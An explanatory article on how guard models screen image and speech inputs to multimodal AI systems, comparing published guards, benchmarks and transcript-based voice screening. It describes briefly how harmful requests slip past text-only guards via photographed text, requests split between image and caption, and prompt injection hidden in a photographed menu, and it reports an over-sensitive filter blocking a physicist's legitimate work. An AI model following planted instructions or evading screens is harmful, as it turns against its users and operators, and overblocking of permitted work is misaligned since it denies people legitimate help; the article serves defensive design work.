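# Screening Voice and Image Inputs to Multimodal AI Models for Harmful Intent

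## What prompt screening is and what it misses in images and speech

Prompt screening is checking a user's input to an AI model for harmful intent, before or while the model answers. A guard model usually does this. It is a separate classifier, often a small language model, that labels an input or a reply safe or unsafe under a policy, the written rules that define what is unsafe in a given product. The earliest filters used fixed rules and often missed new kinds of abuse, and classifiers built on language models have largely replaced them.

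Most prompt screening was developed for typed text. Chat products now also accept photographs, screenshots and speech, which a classifier built for typed text can't take as input. Developers can either convert the image or recording to text and screen that, or train a classifier that takes it directly.

### Where the guard model sits

Developers train the main model to refuse harmful requests, and its refusals come from the same network that would otherwise write the answer. A guard model is separate from that network. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, December 2025), which introduced the guard model OmniGuard-7B, makes the usual case for having one, which is that safety training of the main model takes time and compute, can weaken its reasoning, needs expensive retraining to fix new faults, and still leaves the model open to low-effort jailbreaks (prompts written to get around that training).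 OpenAI uses both safety training and a separate guard.

The main model processes the images and audio a user sends, so it may refuse a request that the guard never received. If the guard can't process these inputs, the product loses that layer of protection but still has the main model's own refusals.

A guard in front of the main model holds the prompt back until the guard has labeled it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a documentation page for its agent-building toolkit, recommends this arrangement where safety and cost matter more than speed, because a blocked prompt then uses no tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) and sets off no tools. By default, the toolkit runs the guard and the main model at the same time. The user waits less, but the main model may run a tool before the guard flags the prompt, which matters a good deal if the tool sends email.

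A guard can also check the main model's reply. Many such guards need the finished reply, so they are poorly suited to products that display text as the model generates it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, presents a streaming guard that classifies the reply token by token. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns developers that a classifier may flag an appropriate refusal because it mentions the harmful subject.

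According to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a guard with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB of memory. This memory requirement is the reason for using small guards such as *GLiGuard* (2026), which labels prompts and replies in a single pass. In its developers' own tests on nine benchmarks, GLiGuard scored competitively with models 23 to 90 times its size.

### One text prompt, step by step

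Suppose a company runs a chat product for teenagers and screens it with gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that OpenAI released in October 2025.

The company begins with a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short borderline examples. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best. The guide includes a sample policy on dangerous activities, which sorts content into "valid" and "invalid". Among other things, it forbids instructions or preparation steps that would let a teenager attempt a dangerous stunt.

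A user then types, "Tell me how to do the Benadryl challenge," referring to an online dare to take too much of an allergy medicine. The guard model receives the policy and the prompt together, and it should label the prompt "invalid" because the user wants instructions. The policy lists "Why is the Benadryl Challenge dangerous?" as an example of allowed content, although it contains the same alarming words. A keyword filter would treat the two prompts alike. A harmless input that shares the vocabulary of a harmful one is called a hard benign example.

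The guide describes labels that can be a 0 or 1, a category code, or a fuller record with the rules that apply and a sentence of reasoning. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the product.

The company can block a flagged prompt, send it to a human reviewer or act against an account that keeps submitting such prompts. OpenAI advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) proposes a gentler option, in which the guard's explanation is placed before the user's prompt and the main model responds to both together.

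Many guards apply a policy that was fixed when they were trained. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional safety classifier is never shown the policy itself, and instead infers what counts as unsafe from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it. Developers have to choose those examples carefully. The Qwen Team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that its model would not learn to treat the verb as a sign of harm. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it runs small, fast classifiers first to decide which content the slower model should assess. But a classifier trained only on labelled sentences has not learned what a harmful photograph looks like.

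### How a picture or a recording gets past a text classifier

A language model works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For typed text, the software splits the prompt into tokens, looks up a vector for each token, and passes the sequence of vectors through the network.

In a common design, an image encoder (a separate neural network) divides a picture into small squares and computes vectors from them, and a further layer converts these to the same length as the text vectors. For sound, the software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time, and an audio encoder computes vectors from successive slices of it. The picture or audio vectors are then placed in the same sequence as the vectors from the typed words, and one network processes them all. Zhu, Wen and colleagues describe this mapping of different inputs into one shared space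 as the prevailing approach. It doesn't have to produce a written version of what the picture shows or the speaker says.

If the teenager instead writes the Benadryl request on paper and uploads a photograph of it with the text "What does this say?", a guard that reads only the text field receives those four words and correctly labels them harmless. The main model also receives the vectors from the photograph, from which it can make out the handwriting, and it may well answer the request after reading it. Retraining the guard on more text would not help, because the request was never in its input. With a voice message, the text field may be empty.

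OpenAI met this problem when it first gave GPT-4 image input. The *GPTV System Card*, from September 2023, describes a user who submits an image containing a question about building a bomb. In response, OpenAI used optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from images, and computed moderation scores on the extracted text. In a test on screenshots of prompts that the model should refuse, the company reached its internal target of 100% refusals. That figure covers the combined effect of the model's own training and the surrounding refusal system, so it doesn't measure how much the screen alone would have caught.

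OCR helps detect harmful content only when that content is written in the image. The same system card describes prompts that replace the most harmful words with photographs, such as a knife for the verb "kill", leaving OCR no text to extract for those words. Zhu, Wen and colleagues give an undisguised example, the sentence "I want to fly" beside a photograph of a person on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest a suicide risk. Harm that appears only when two inputs are read together is a joint risk, and a guard that checks the sentence and the photograph separately can miss it.

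### Counting the errors

A tester measures a screen by running it on prompts that people have already labelled. Take a made-up test of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a screen flags 80 of 100 harmful inputs and 45 of 900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful inputs it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, is 80 of 125, or 64%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is 5%. Precision and the false positive rate both concern false alarms, and people easily mix them up. In this example, the screen flags only 5% of harmless inputs, but more than a third of its flags are false alarms because harmless inputs greatly outnumber harmful ones.

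F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

or 71 on a scale of 0 to 100. The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two numbers, so a screen cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. The formula makes no use of the 855 harmless prompts that passed. It also gives a different result for the same screen when the proportion of harmful prompts changes, which is one reason to be wary of comparing F1 scores from different tests.

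### How well text guards do on text

A text guard's score on text is the baseline for judging its performance on speech or images converted to text. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran existing guards on nine text benchmarks while testing their own multimodal guard. The existing guards included Meta's Llama Guard 3, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard has a strict setting, which counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe, and a loose setting, which counts them as safe. The last column below is calculated from the published scores and sample sizes.

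| Guard model | Average F1, all nine sets | ToxicChat alone | Other eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.7 | 48.7 | 81.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.1 | 65.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 84.3 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 76.4 | 63.6 | 85.4 |

The averages give larger benchmarks more weight, and ToxicChat, a collection of real user queries to an open-source chatbot, supplies 5,083 of the 12,280 prompts. It accounts for most of the difference between the guards' averages. Without it, WildGuard and both settings of Qwen3Guard score within a point of each other, and Llama Guard 3 scores four or five points lower.

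The loose and strict settings use the same underlying model and differ only in how they treat borderline prompts. The loose setting scores 18 points higher on ToxicChat, while the strict setting scores about 4 points higher on Aegis2.0, another of the nine sets. The people who labelled those benchmarks evidently used different thresholds for harm, and an F1 score partly measures agreement with the labellers.

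The Qwen Team's own report gives higher scores, 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 89.3 for Qwen3Guard 4B. It averages seven benchmarks with equal weights, and for Qwen3Guard it uses the better of the loose and strict settings on each benchmark. A live product has to pick one setting in advance. On the same seven benchmarks, the loose setting averages 86.2 and the strict one 85.6. A fair summary of these tests is that a good text guard scores about 85, give or take a few points.

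### Carrying a text guard over to pictures and speech

Whether a text guard "works" on pictures or speech is really three questions, and a guard can pass one and fail the next.

The guards in the table above do not accept images, video or audio, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues mark all three with dashes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) likewise describes the gpt-oss-safeguard models as text-only. OpenAI's hosted moderation model takes text and images but does not classify audio, so developers need to transcribe speech before screening it with that model.

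OpenAI's moderation model accepts images, but only six of its 13 categories cover them: three for self-harm, two for violence, and one for sexual content. The "illicit" category, for advice on committing crimes, covers only text. If a developer submits a photo of a page of shoplifting instructions with no accompanying text, the model returns a score of 0 for "illicit" because the category doesn't cover images, but the developer could easily take the score to mean that the page is harmless. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI promised to work on extending image coverage to more categories, but it has added none since it introduced image input. Speech poses a similar problem, since a hostile tone can carry a threat that the words alone do not.

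Llama Guard 4, Meta's later guard, accepts both text and images. In tests by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, its average F1 was 62.8 on text prompts and 38.8 on the image benchmarks. The two averages come from different benchmarks with different labelling rules, so the gap does not show how much accuracy the model loses when it moves from text to images. On one image set, LLaVAGuard, the model scored 3.9, which means it flagged almost none of the pictures that the set counts as harmful. This seems more likely to result from a different definition of harm than from an inability to make out the pictures. A cleaner test would give the same classifier the same request twice, once typed and once photographed.

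## Deciding what the screen should catch

Guards and benchmarks use different definitions of harm, so a developer has to define it in a policy before choosing or evaluating a guard. A policy written for typed prompts is a starting point, but speech and pictures bring harms that typed prompts don't.

### Four kinds of harmful input

Harmful voice and image inputs are often requests that could have been typed. A user who asks aloud how to open a neighbour's front door without a key, or photographs the question on a sticky note, wants the same thing as a user who types it. The text policy already covers this request, so the developer only needs to extract the words from the recording or photograph.

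In other inputs, the picture or sound is itself harmful, such as an image that degrades a real person or a recording of someone screaming in distress. A transcript of the scream would be empty. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a guard for audio and a test set called AudioSafetyBench, and lists six groups of harmful sounds: gunfire and explosions, distress, sexual sounds, forced entry, struggles, and crashes. The developer also has to decide how to respond when the guard detects one of these sounds. A scream sent to a voice assistant may mean the user needs help, and blocking the message would then be the worst response.

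Harm can depend on who is speaking. A companion app may allow flirtatious talk from adults, but its operator will want to stop the same words in a child's voice, even though the transcripts are identical. Kang and colleagues treat imitated public figures in a similar way. More people will believe an announcement that the polls close early if they hear it in a well-known politician's cloned voice than in a stranger's. Their detector recognises more than 6,000 public figures by voice and has one more label for children. It has no label for synthetic speech, so it should label both a genuine recording of the politician and a good clone with the politician's name. An operator who wants to ban impersonation but allow real recordings would need another detector.

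The last kind is joint risk, as with "I want to fly" and the photograph of a person on a rooftop. In a second example, Zhu, Wen and colleagues see a criminal motive in a video of police on patrol paired with the question "How to overcome obstacles". This example is less convincing, since someone preparing for a police fitness test could send the same pair. Labels for joint risk depend on guessing what the user wants, and two careful people may disagree.

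*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a report on a guard for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group, makes joint risk easier to test for. Its test set labels each harmful image-text pair by whether the harm lies in the image, the text, both, or only their combination. The researchers built the last kind by splitting a harmful request between a picture and a sentence until each looked innocent on its own. A guard could miss all of these pairs while catching every other kind, and a single average score would hide that.

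### Harmful intent and harmful content

A content moderator who uploads a violent picture and asks the model to label it has no harmful intent. In the rooftop example, neither input has harmful content, but the user may intend harm. Prompt screening is meant to detect intent, but developers often train guards on labels that describe content.

Shieldstral, a guard for text and images that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is an example. Its technical report, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), describes three training questions for an image with accompanying text: whether the image is unsafe, whether the text is unsafe, and whether the combination is unsafe. The combination counts as unsafe if either part is. Under that rule, the moderator's request is unsafe and the rooftop pair is safe, because both parts of the pair are safe. If the policy concerns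 intent, a guard that learned this rule perfectly would get both examples wrong.

Screening for intent also has a weakness, because the guard can infer the user's purpose only from what the user sends, and anyone can claim to be a moderator. The operator often knows more about what its users are doing. A firm that sells moderation software knows that its customers upload violent pictures as part of their work, while the operator of a homework app can assume that its users don't. Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is unacceptable whatever purpose the user states, so a workable policy will probably need rules about both content and intent.

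The harmful intent may also belong to someone other than the user. Suppose a tourist photographs a menu and asks for a translation, but small print on the menu instructs AI models to recommend the most expensive dish. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a third party plants instructions in material that a model will process. A guard may be right to flag the photograph, but the flag should not count against the tourist's account, because the tourist has done nothing wrong. The policy needs a separate label for this case and a separate response, such as removing the planted text.

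Calvi and colleagues gave prompt injection its own category in Shieldstral's training text, alongside jailbreaks. But the visual categories they trained on cover sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content, so planted text in a picture falls outside them. They also left prompt injection out of their test of new rules, reasoning that outside benchmarks cover it, although none of the 16 benchmarks they used is dedicated to planted instructions. Their results don't show how well Shieldstral would handle the menu.

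### Where AudioSafetyBench got its categories

Kang and colleagues took their categories from the published safety policies of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify for podcasts, Zoom for meetings, Discord and WhatsApp for voice chat, and Twitch for live streams. They used a language model to help extract the enforceable rules and sort them into one hierarchy. For spoken content, they have 15 risk categories, such as hate, self-harm, weapons, fraud, misinformation and unauthorized advice, in addition to the harmful sounds and the speaker labels.

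Real policies are a better source than a researcher's own list of worries, but these platforms mostly carry speech from one person to others, and their rules protect the listeners. Someone talking to an AI model may have no audience. For example, a user might play a politician's false claim to an assistant and ask whether it is true. Kang and colleagues count a public figure's voice combined with misinformation among the severe risks, yet this user has a good reason for sending it. They also use the combination to screen the output of services that generate speech, where it fits better.

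To make the unsafe examples in AudioSafetyBench, researchers scripted violations, generated speech in controlled voices and collected recordings of harmful sounds. They kept an example only if the audio was natural and intelligible, an ordinary moderation tool did not flag its transcript, and a human reviewer confirmed that it broke the policy. Discarding the examples that the tool flagged deliberately makes the test hard, so an off-the-shelf transcript screen will look worse on this benchmark than it would on everyday harmful speech. Anyone using the benchmark to compare screening methods should allow for that.

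A guard that flagged every siren would do well on a test made only of harmful recordings. Kang and colleagues therefore added hard benign examples, such as a siren in a film, a news report, a history lesson or a safety course that mentions weapons. The English spoken-content part has 4,275 unsafe examples and 4,275 hard benign ones. In the human check, they kept only examples on which all three annotators agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the borderline cases, where an operator most needs to know what the guard will do.

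They then translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages and generated speech from the translations. Each translation keeps the label of its English original, so the test measures whether a guard can apply one set of rules in many languages. It can't show whether speakers of those languages would consider the same examples harmful.

### Fixed categories or rules supplied at run time

Once the policy exists, the developer has to get it into the guard. OmniGuard-7B chooses from a fixed list of violation categories and adds a written critique explaining its choice. A fixed list lets the guard's makers collect thousands of examples for each category and test it before release, and the operator doesn't have to write anything.

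Operators disagree about what to block. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), which announced the model, points out that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool can be harmful on a mental-health platform. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, add that a gesture can be offensive in one culture and neutral in another, which matters more for pictures than for typed text.

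A poorly fitted filter also hinders harmless users. The Decoder reports in *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* that a medical physicist called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear". Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found that the system sent 8 to 9% of tasks to a weaker model. A filter with run-time rules could allow the physicist's work, but only if someone who controls the filter wrote the exception.

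AudioGuard falls between the two designs. Its detectors score a fixed set of labels from 0 to 1, and the operator writes rules that combine these scores, such as "block if child's voice and sexual content both score at least 0.5". The operator can change the rules without retraining the detectors. But rules can only use labels the detectors already have, so a ban on gambling advice, for example, would need new training.

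### How Shieldstral applies a rule

Shieldstral has no fixed list. The operator writes a rule as a yes/no question in plain language, and the model answers it.

Suppose a homework app for children wants to keep out gambling, and a user uploads a photograph of a betting slip with the text "Which of these should I pick?" The operator's software sends Shieldstral a prompt in three parts:

1. An instruction that sets the context and the strictness: "You are reviewing messages to a homework app for children. Flag borderline cases."
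2. The question: "Does this content encourage or ask for help with gambling?"
3. The photograph and the user's text.

The model processes all of this in one pass. Like any language model, it could then assign a number, called a logit, to every token that might come next. Shieldstral computes only the logits for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

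If the logit for "yes" is 2 and the logit for "no" is 0, the score is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. The standard threshold is 0.5, so the software flags the message.

Mistral calls the result a safety score, but here a high score means a violation. The meaning depends on how the question is worded. About 30% of the image questions used in training instead ask whether the image is safe, such as "Is this image safe from violence?", so a high score means the image is fine. An operator who uses both kinds of question has to track what a high score means for each. Each pass answers only one question, so an operator with 20 separate rules must either run the model 20 times or combine the rules into a broader question.

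Most of the work went into the training data. Calvi and colleagues assembled about 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated by a language model, and 4.5 million with images. The public datasets use incompatible categories, so the team rewrote every label as the answer to a yes/no question, which let them train on all the datasets together. The instructions ranged from strict for jailbreak attempts to lenient for datasets about the quality of replies.

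The generated examples teach Shieldstral to apply the specific rule in each question. A language model rewrote a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one, for instance by describing a kidnapping without physical violence. Shieldstral then received the text with a question about each rule and had to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A guard that has only learned to recognise unpleasant content would answer "yes" to both.

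In a validation test with unfamiliar categories, a version of the model trained only on public data had 90.8% precision but only 46.0% recall, so it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated examples raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 75.9%. The team then blended the weights of three versions of the model, which brought precision to 92.0% and recall to 85.7%. These results may overstate the improvement because the same language models generated the training and validation texts. The team used different language models for the final test.

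By its makers' own measurements, Shieldstral, a model with roughly 3 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 84.9 on text. That is level with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's guard, and about what a good text guard scores in the tests described earlier. On images and image-text pairs, Shieldstral averages 83.8 across three benchmarks, compared with 77.6 for OmniGuard-7B and 71.6 for LlavaGuard-7B, a guard built for images, though LlavaGuard-7B came first on LlavaGuard's own benchmark.

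Adaptability, the ability to apply rules that were not in the training data, is the measure closest to the operator's problem. Shieldstral scores 91.3 on it, and the larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scores 94.1. The larger model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes far more computing time than Shieldstral's single-token answer. Giving up about three points to save that time seems reasonable for a product that screens every message.

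The adaptability test contains only text, though. For images, Calvi and colleagues generated about 2,000 phrasings of questions, all from a taxonomy of only 14 subcategories. Nobody has yet shown that Shieldstral can apply an unfamiliar rule, such as the ban on betting slips, to a photograph. The test categories were also designed not to overlap, while those in real policies usually do. Operators outside the English-speaking world have reason for caution, because Shieldstral's F1 on prompts is 91.4 in English but 55.5 in Indonesian, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B reaches 78.5.

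### Checking a list of rules

SingGuard takes the operator's whole list of rules at once. In its slow mode, the model summarises the content, then checks the rules in order, marking each as hit, not hit or not applicable and citing evidence. If a rule is hit, the model answers "unsafe" and names the rule. It answers "safe" only after checking the whole list. This output is more useful than a score of 0.88 to an operator who has to explain a decision to a user.

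The slow mode takes 7.28 seconds per example. A fast mode skips the reasoning and takes 0.43 seconds. The hybrid mode takes 0.67 seconds on average. In this mode, the model gives a quick answer and reasons through the rules only if its confidence in that answer is below a set threshold.

Bai and colleagues trained the model on examples whose correct label changes with the rules. They took a piece of content, edited a rule by adding an exemption or widening its scope, and relabeled the content under the edited rule. Their test uses the same approach, with 500 examples for each of four situations. When a new rule applies, the model has to find it among two to four others that don't. The table shows the share of correct answers for this model and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model included for comparison.

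| Situation | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by default, and a new rule forbids it | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe by default, and no rule applies | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe by default, but no rule applies any more | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Safe by default, but a new rule forbids it | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 72.0% | 74.2% |

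The rise in the average from 64.7% to 74.2% does on the whole reflect better rule-following, as Bai and colleagues say, but all of it comes from flagging more of what the new rules forbid. SingGuard is slightly worse than the general-purpose model at letting content through when no rule applies. When an operator bans something that the default policy allows, even the slow mode misses 43% of it. In these cases, the slow mode's reasoning adds less than three points over the fast mode, at 17 times the running time.

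These percentages are not comparable with Shieldstral's 91.3, which is an F1 score from a test with one relevant question at a time. SingGuard's task is harder and closer to how an operator with a long policy would use a guard.

Setting rules at run time also carries a risk that a fixed list doesn't. SingGuard may label content "safe" if no active rule covers it, however harmful it is. An operator who replaces the default list with three rules about gambling also removes the default rules on violence. Adding rules to the default list is safer than replacing it.

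### Deciding by precedent

Some rules are hard to put into words, and an operator may find it easier to collect examples of what to block. Yang and colleagues built an image guard for such cases. It keeps a database of past decisions, each with the image, a caption, the policy, the verdict and the reasons for it. For a new image, the guard finds the most similar past image and adds its policy and reasons to the model's prompt. When the model gets one of the original examples wrong, it criticises and rewrites its own caption, then tries again. The decision enters the database only if the new verdict is correct.

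Yang and colleagues tested how well the method adapts to a new policy by training guards on ten categories of unsafe image and then giving them just 16 labelled images from an eleventh. They repeated this with each category in turn as the new one. LlavaGuard averaged an F1 of 49.2 on the new category, compared with 65.9 for the precedent method. LlavaGuard had higher precision (78.4% against 67.2%) but much lower recall (35.9% against 64.7%).

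Precedents also help when the list of policies grows. As the number of policies rose from one to eleven, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 71.2 to 58.4 with every policy written into its prompt, but only from 77.1 to 72.6 with precedents. An F1 of 65.9 on a new policy is still too low to rely on without human review. Unlike Shieldstral, the method also needs labelled images first.

LlavaGuard's low recall matches the results for Shieldstral without its generated examples and for SingGuard on new bans. Most of these guards' errors on unfamiliar rules are missed violations. Operators are unlikely to notice them, because users complain about blocked messages but seldom about messages that should have been blocked. Before relying on a new rule, an operator should collect a few dozen inputs that break it and count how many the guard flags.

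None of these three guards accepts audio, so an operator who wants to use one to apply a newly written rule to speech must transcribe the speech first.

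## Screening speech through its transcript

The cheapest way to screen speech is to transcribe it with automatic speech recognition (ASR) and pass the transcript to the text classifier the product already uses. The operator keeps its policy and review process and adds only a speech recogniser. But the classifier then depends on a transcript that may contain mistakes and that leaves out how the words sounded.

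### How OpenAI has screened voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early use of transcript screening. GPT-4o processed speech without first converting it to text, but OpenAI ran its existing text moderation model over transcripts of the user's speech and the spoken reply. It blocked the reply if either transcript contained harmful language in certain high-severity categories. As an extra restriction for voice, OpenAI also blocked replies to requests for erotic or violent speech, because such content may be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written.

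OpenAI also converted its text safety tests to speech. GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the audio tests. It avoided needless refusals in 81% of the text tests and 82% of the audio tests. These figures measure the model's own refusals, not how many harmful requests the transcript screen caught.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. The system checks inputs and replies during the conversation. It can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the conversation. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these checks use transcripts, the sound itself or both, so outsiders know less about its current voice screening than about the screening it used in 2024. Amazon's (2025) technical report on the voice model Nova Sonic likewise mentions "input and output moderation"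 without explaining how it works.

### Whose transcript the guard reads

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Voice agents* describes a chained design in which one model transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes the answer, and a third model speaks it. The developer can run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds.

In this design, the guard and the main model receive the same transcript. If a teenager says, "Tell me how to do the Benadryl challenge," and the recogniser transcribes "Benadryl" as "better drill", the guard will probably miss the request. The main model may also fail to identify it, unless it infers the drug from the word "challenge".

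A speech-to-speech model processes the audio directly, while a separate recogniser produces the transcript that the guard checks. OpenAI warns in its Realtime API reference that this transcript may differ from the model's interpretation. The guard could then receive "better drill" while the main model interprets the same audio as "Benadryl" and answers.

OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide to its software kit, calls the input transcript "a rough guide to what the user said". The transcript can also arrive after the model has started replying. Developers can turn off automatic replies to screen the transcript first, though this adds some delay. Replies are easier to screen because the model usually generates the transcript faster than the speech plays. By default, the kit runs its checks on every 100 characters of the reply's transcript, and it can often stop an unsafe reply before the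 user hears it.

OpenAI (2025) has also published an example in which the voice model itself transcribes each user turn in a separate request. The guard then screens a transcript from the same model that answers the user, which should reduce the mismatch but may not remove it, since the model follows different instructions in each request.

### How accurate a transcript screen can be

AudioGuard, by Kang and colleagues, screens spoken content through its transcript. Whisper-Large-v3, a speech recogniser, transcribes the recording. TextGuard, a fine-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 3 model, then labels the transcript safe or assigns it to one of AudioSafetyBench's risk categories. A separate detector handles voices and other sounds.

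Kang and colleagues compared TextGuard with general-purpose models that received the recording and a prompt listing the categories. The table shows how often each system correctly judged the spoken content safe or unsafe.

| Test set | TextGuard, from transcripts | Gemini 3, from audio | GPT-Audio, from audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 93.6% | 93.4% | 84.6% |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs set | 95.9% | 90.2% | 87.6% |
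| Nemotron-Audio | 86.2% | 72.3% | 60.5% |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 84.9% | 84.9% | 91.6% |
| AdvWave | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

On the main speech test, TextGuard and Gemini 3 score almost the same, so a small text model can match a much larger audio model when the harm is in the words. The comparison favours TextGuard, though, because Kang and colleagues trained it on their own categories, while the other models had only the prompt. A better test of transcript screening would give Gemini 3 the recording in one run and the transcript in another.

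TextGuard's clearest lead on an outside benchmark is on Nemotron-Audio, but those figures should be treated with caution. Kang and colleagues report a combined score, which counts an answer as correct only if both the content and the sound labels are right. On Nemotron-Audio, AudioGuard scores 91.3% on this combined measure but only 86.2% on content alone. The combined score cannot be higher than the content score if both come from the same examples and follow the stated definitions.

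An ordinary moderation tool had missed every unsafe example in AudioSafetyBench, yet TextGuard scored high on the benchmark. This suggests that most of the transcripts contained evidence of harm that the tool failed to detect. An operator whose transcript screen misses a lot of harmful speech may therefore gain more from a better text classifier than from a new audio model.

### Training on faulty transcripts

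A text classifier usually learns from clean, punctuated sentences, but a transcript may have wrong words and missing punctuation. Kang and colleagues prepared TextGuard for such transcripts by converting training text to speech and transcribing the result, which introduced realistic recognition mistakes. This removed more than a third of the classification errors on both test sets, raising accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on the main speech test and from 93.2% to 95.9% on the ElevenLabs set.

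An, Lee and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*. Their hate-speech classifier was 77.0% accurate on transcripts of human recordings after training on clean text, but 74.7% accurate after training on transcripts. They suspect that the second version overfitted to the recogniser's mistakes. The test had only 300 recordings, so the difference is about seven recordings, too few to settle the matter. They also trained the second version only on transcripts, and a mixture of transcripts and clean text might have done better.

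AudioGuard's gain is more convincing, but it may be smaller in real use. The test recordings also contain computer-generated speech, so their transcription errors probably resemble those in the training data more than errors from real callers' speech would.

### Sixteen languages besides English

Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard's safety judgement only in English, then tested it in 17 languages. F1 rose in all of them compared with the untrained base model. These are five of the results:

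| Language | F1 before safety training | F1 after English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 65.7 | 86.2 |
| French | 54.7 | 69.2 |
| Chinese | 46.2 | 62.1 |
| Arabic | 43.1 | 58.4 |
| Hindi | 41.5 | 56.2 |

The improvement carries over to every language other than English, with gains of 13 to 17 points, which Kang and colleagues describe as strong generalisation. But English gained about 20 points, so the gap between English and Hindi widened from 24 points to 30.

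The final scores are also low in absolute terms. If the translated examples are half harmful and half harmless, like the English ones, a guard that flagged every message would have an F1 of 66.7. TextGuard scores below that in 13 of the 17 languages. These results do not justify launching a voice product in Hindi.

Recognition errors may explain some of the gap, but language models trained mostly on English also do worse on typed text in other languages. Shieldstral did far worse on Indonesian text prompts than on English ones. To separate the two causes, a developer could run the classifier on the original written translations and then on transcripts of the same sentences read aloud.

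### From word errors to missed requests

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. A tester compares the transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides the total by the number of words in the correct version (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

"Tell me how to do the Benadryl challenge" has eight words. If the recogniser transcribes "Benadryl" as "better drill", it makes one substitution and one insertion, so the word error rate is 25%. If it produces "Tell me how do a Benadryl challenge", it deletes "to" and substitutes "a" for "the", which also gives 25%, but this transcript still contains everything a guard needs to identify the request.

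Amazon measured word error rates for several systems in 2025. The first figure in each cell below is for people reading sentences from Wikipedia, and the second is for audiobooks.

| Recogniser | English | Spanish | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper v2, in OpenAI's Realtime interface | 8.0% / 8.2% | 3.6% / 5.7% | 5.3% / 7.6% | 9.1% / 8.1% | 3.5% / 15.5% |
| gpt-4o-transcribe, in the same interface | 3.8% / 6.6% | 4.2% / 4.7% | 3.2% / 7.3% | 4.6% / 5.6% | 2.8% / 8.7% |
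| Nova Sonic | 3.7% / 4.3% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 3.8% / 3.9% | 4.5% / 3.8% | 2.8% / 8.7% |

Transcript accuracy depends on both the recogniser and the kind of recording. Whisper's error rate in Italian is more than four times as high on audiobooks as on Wikipedia sentences. Amazon was testing its own product against competitors, and all the speakers in the tests were reading prepared text in widely spoken European languages. A user who hesitates, changes their mind mid-sentence or calls from a busy street will probably get a worse transcript.

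These rates don't translate directly into screening errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) studies a related task, detecting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech. The keywords most useful to the classifier accounted for only 9% of the word errors, while very common words such as "the" accounted for a large proportion. This helps explain why transcripts with many errors could still give results as accurate as manual transcripts did.

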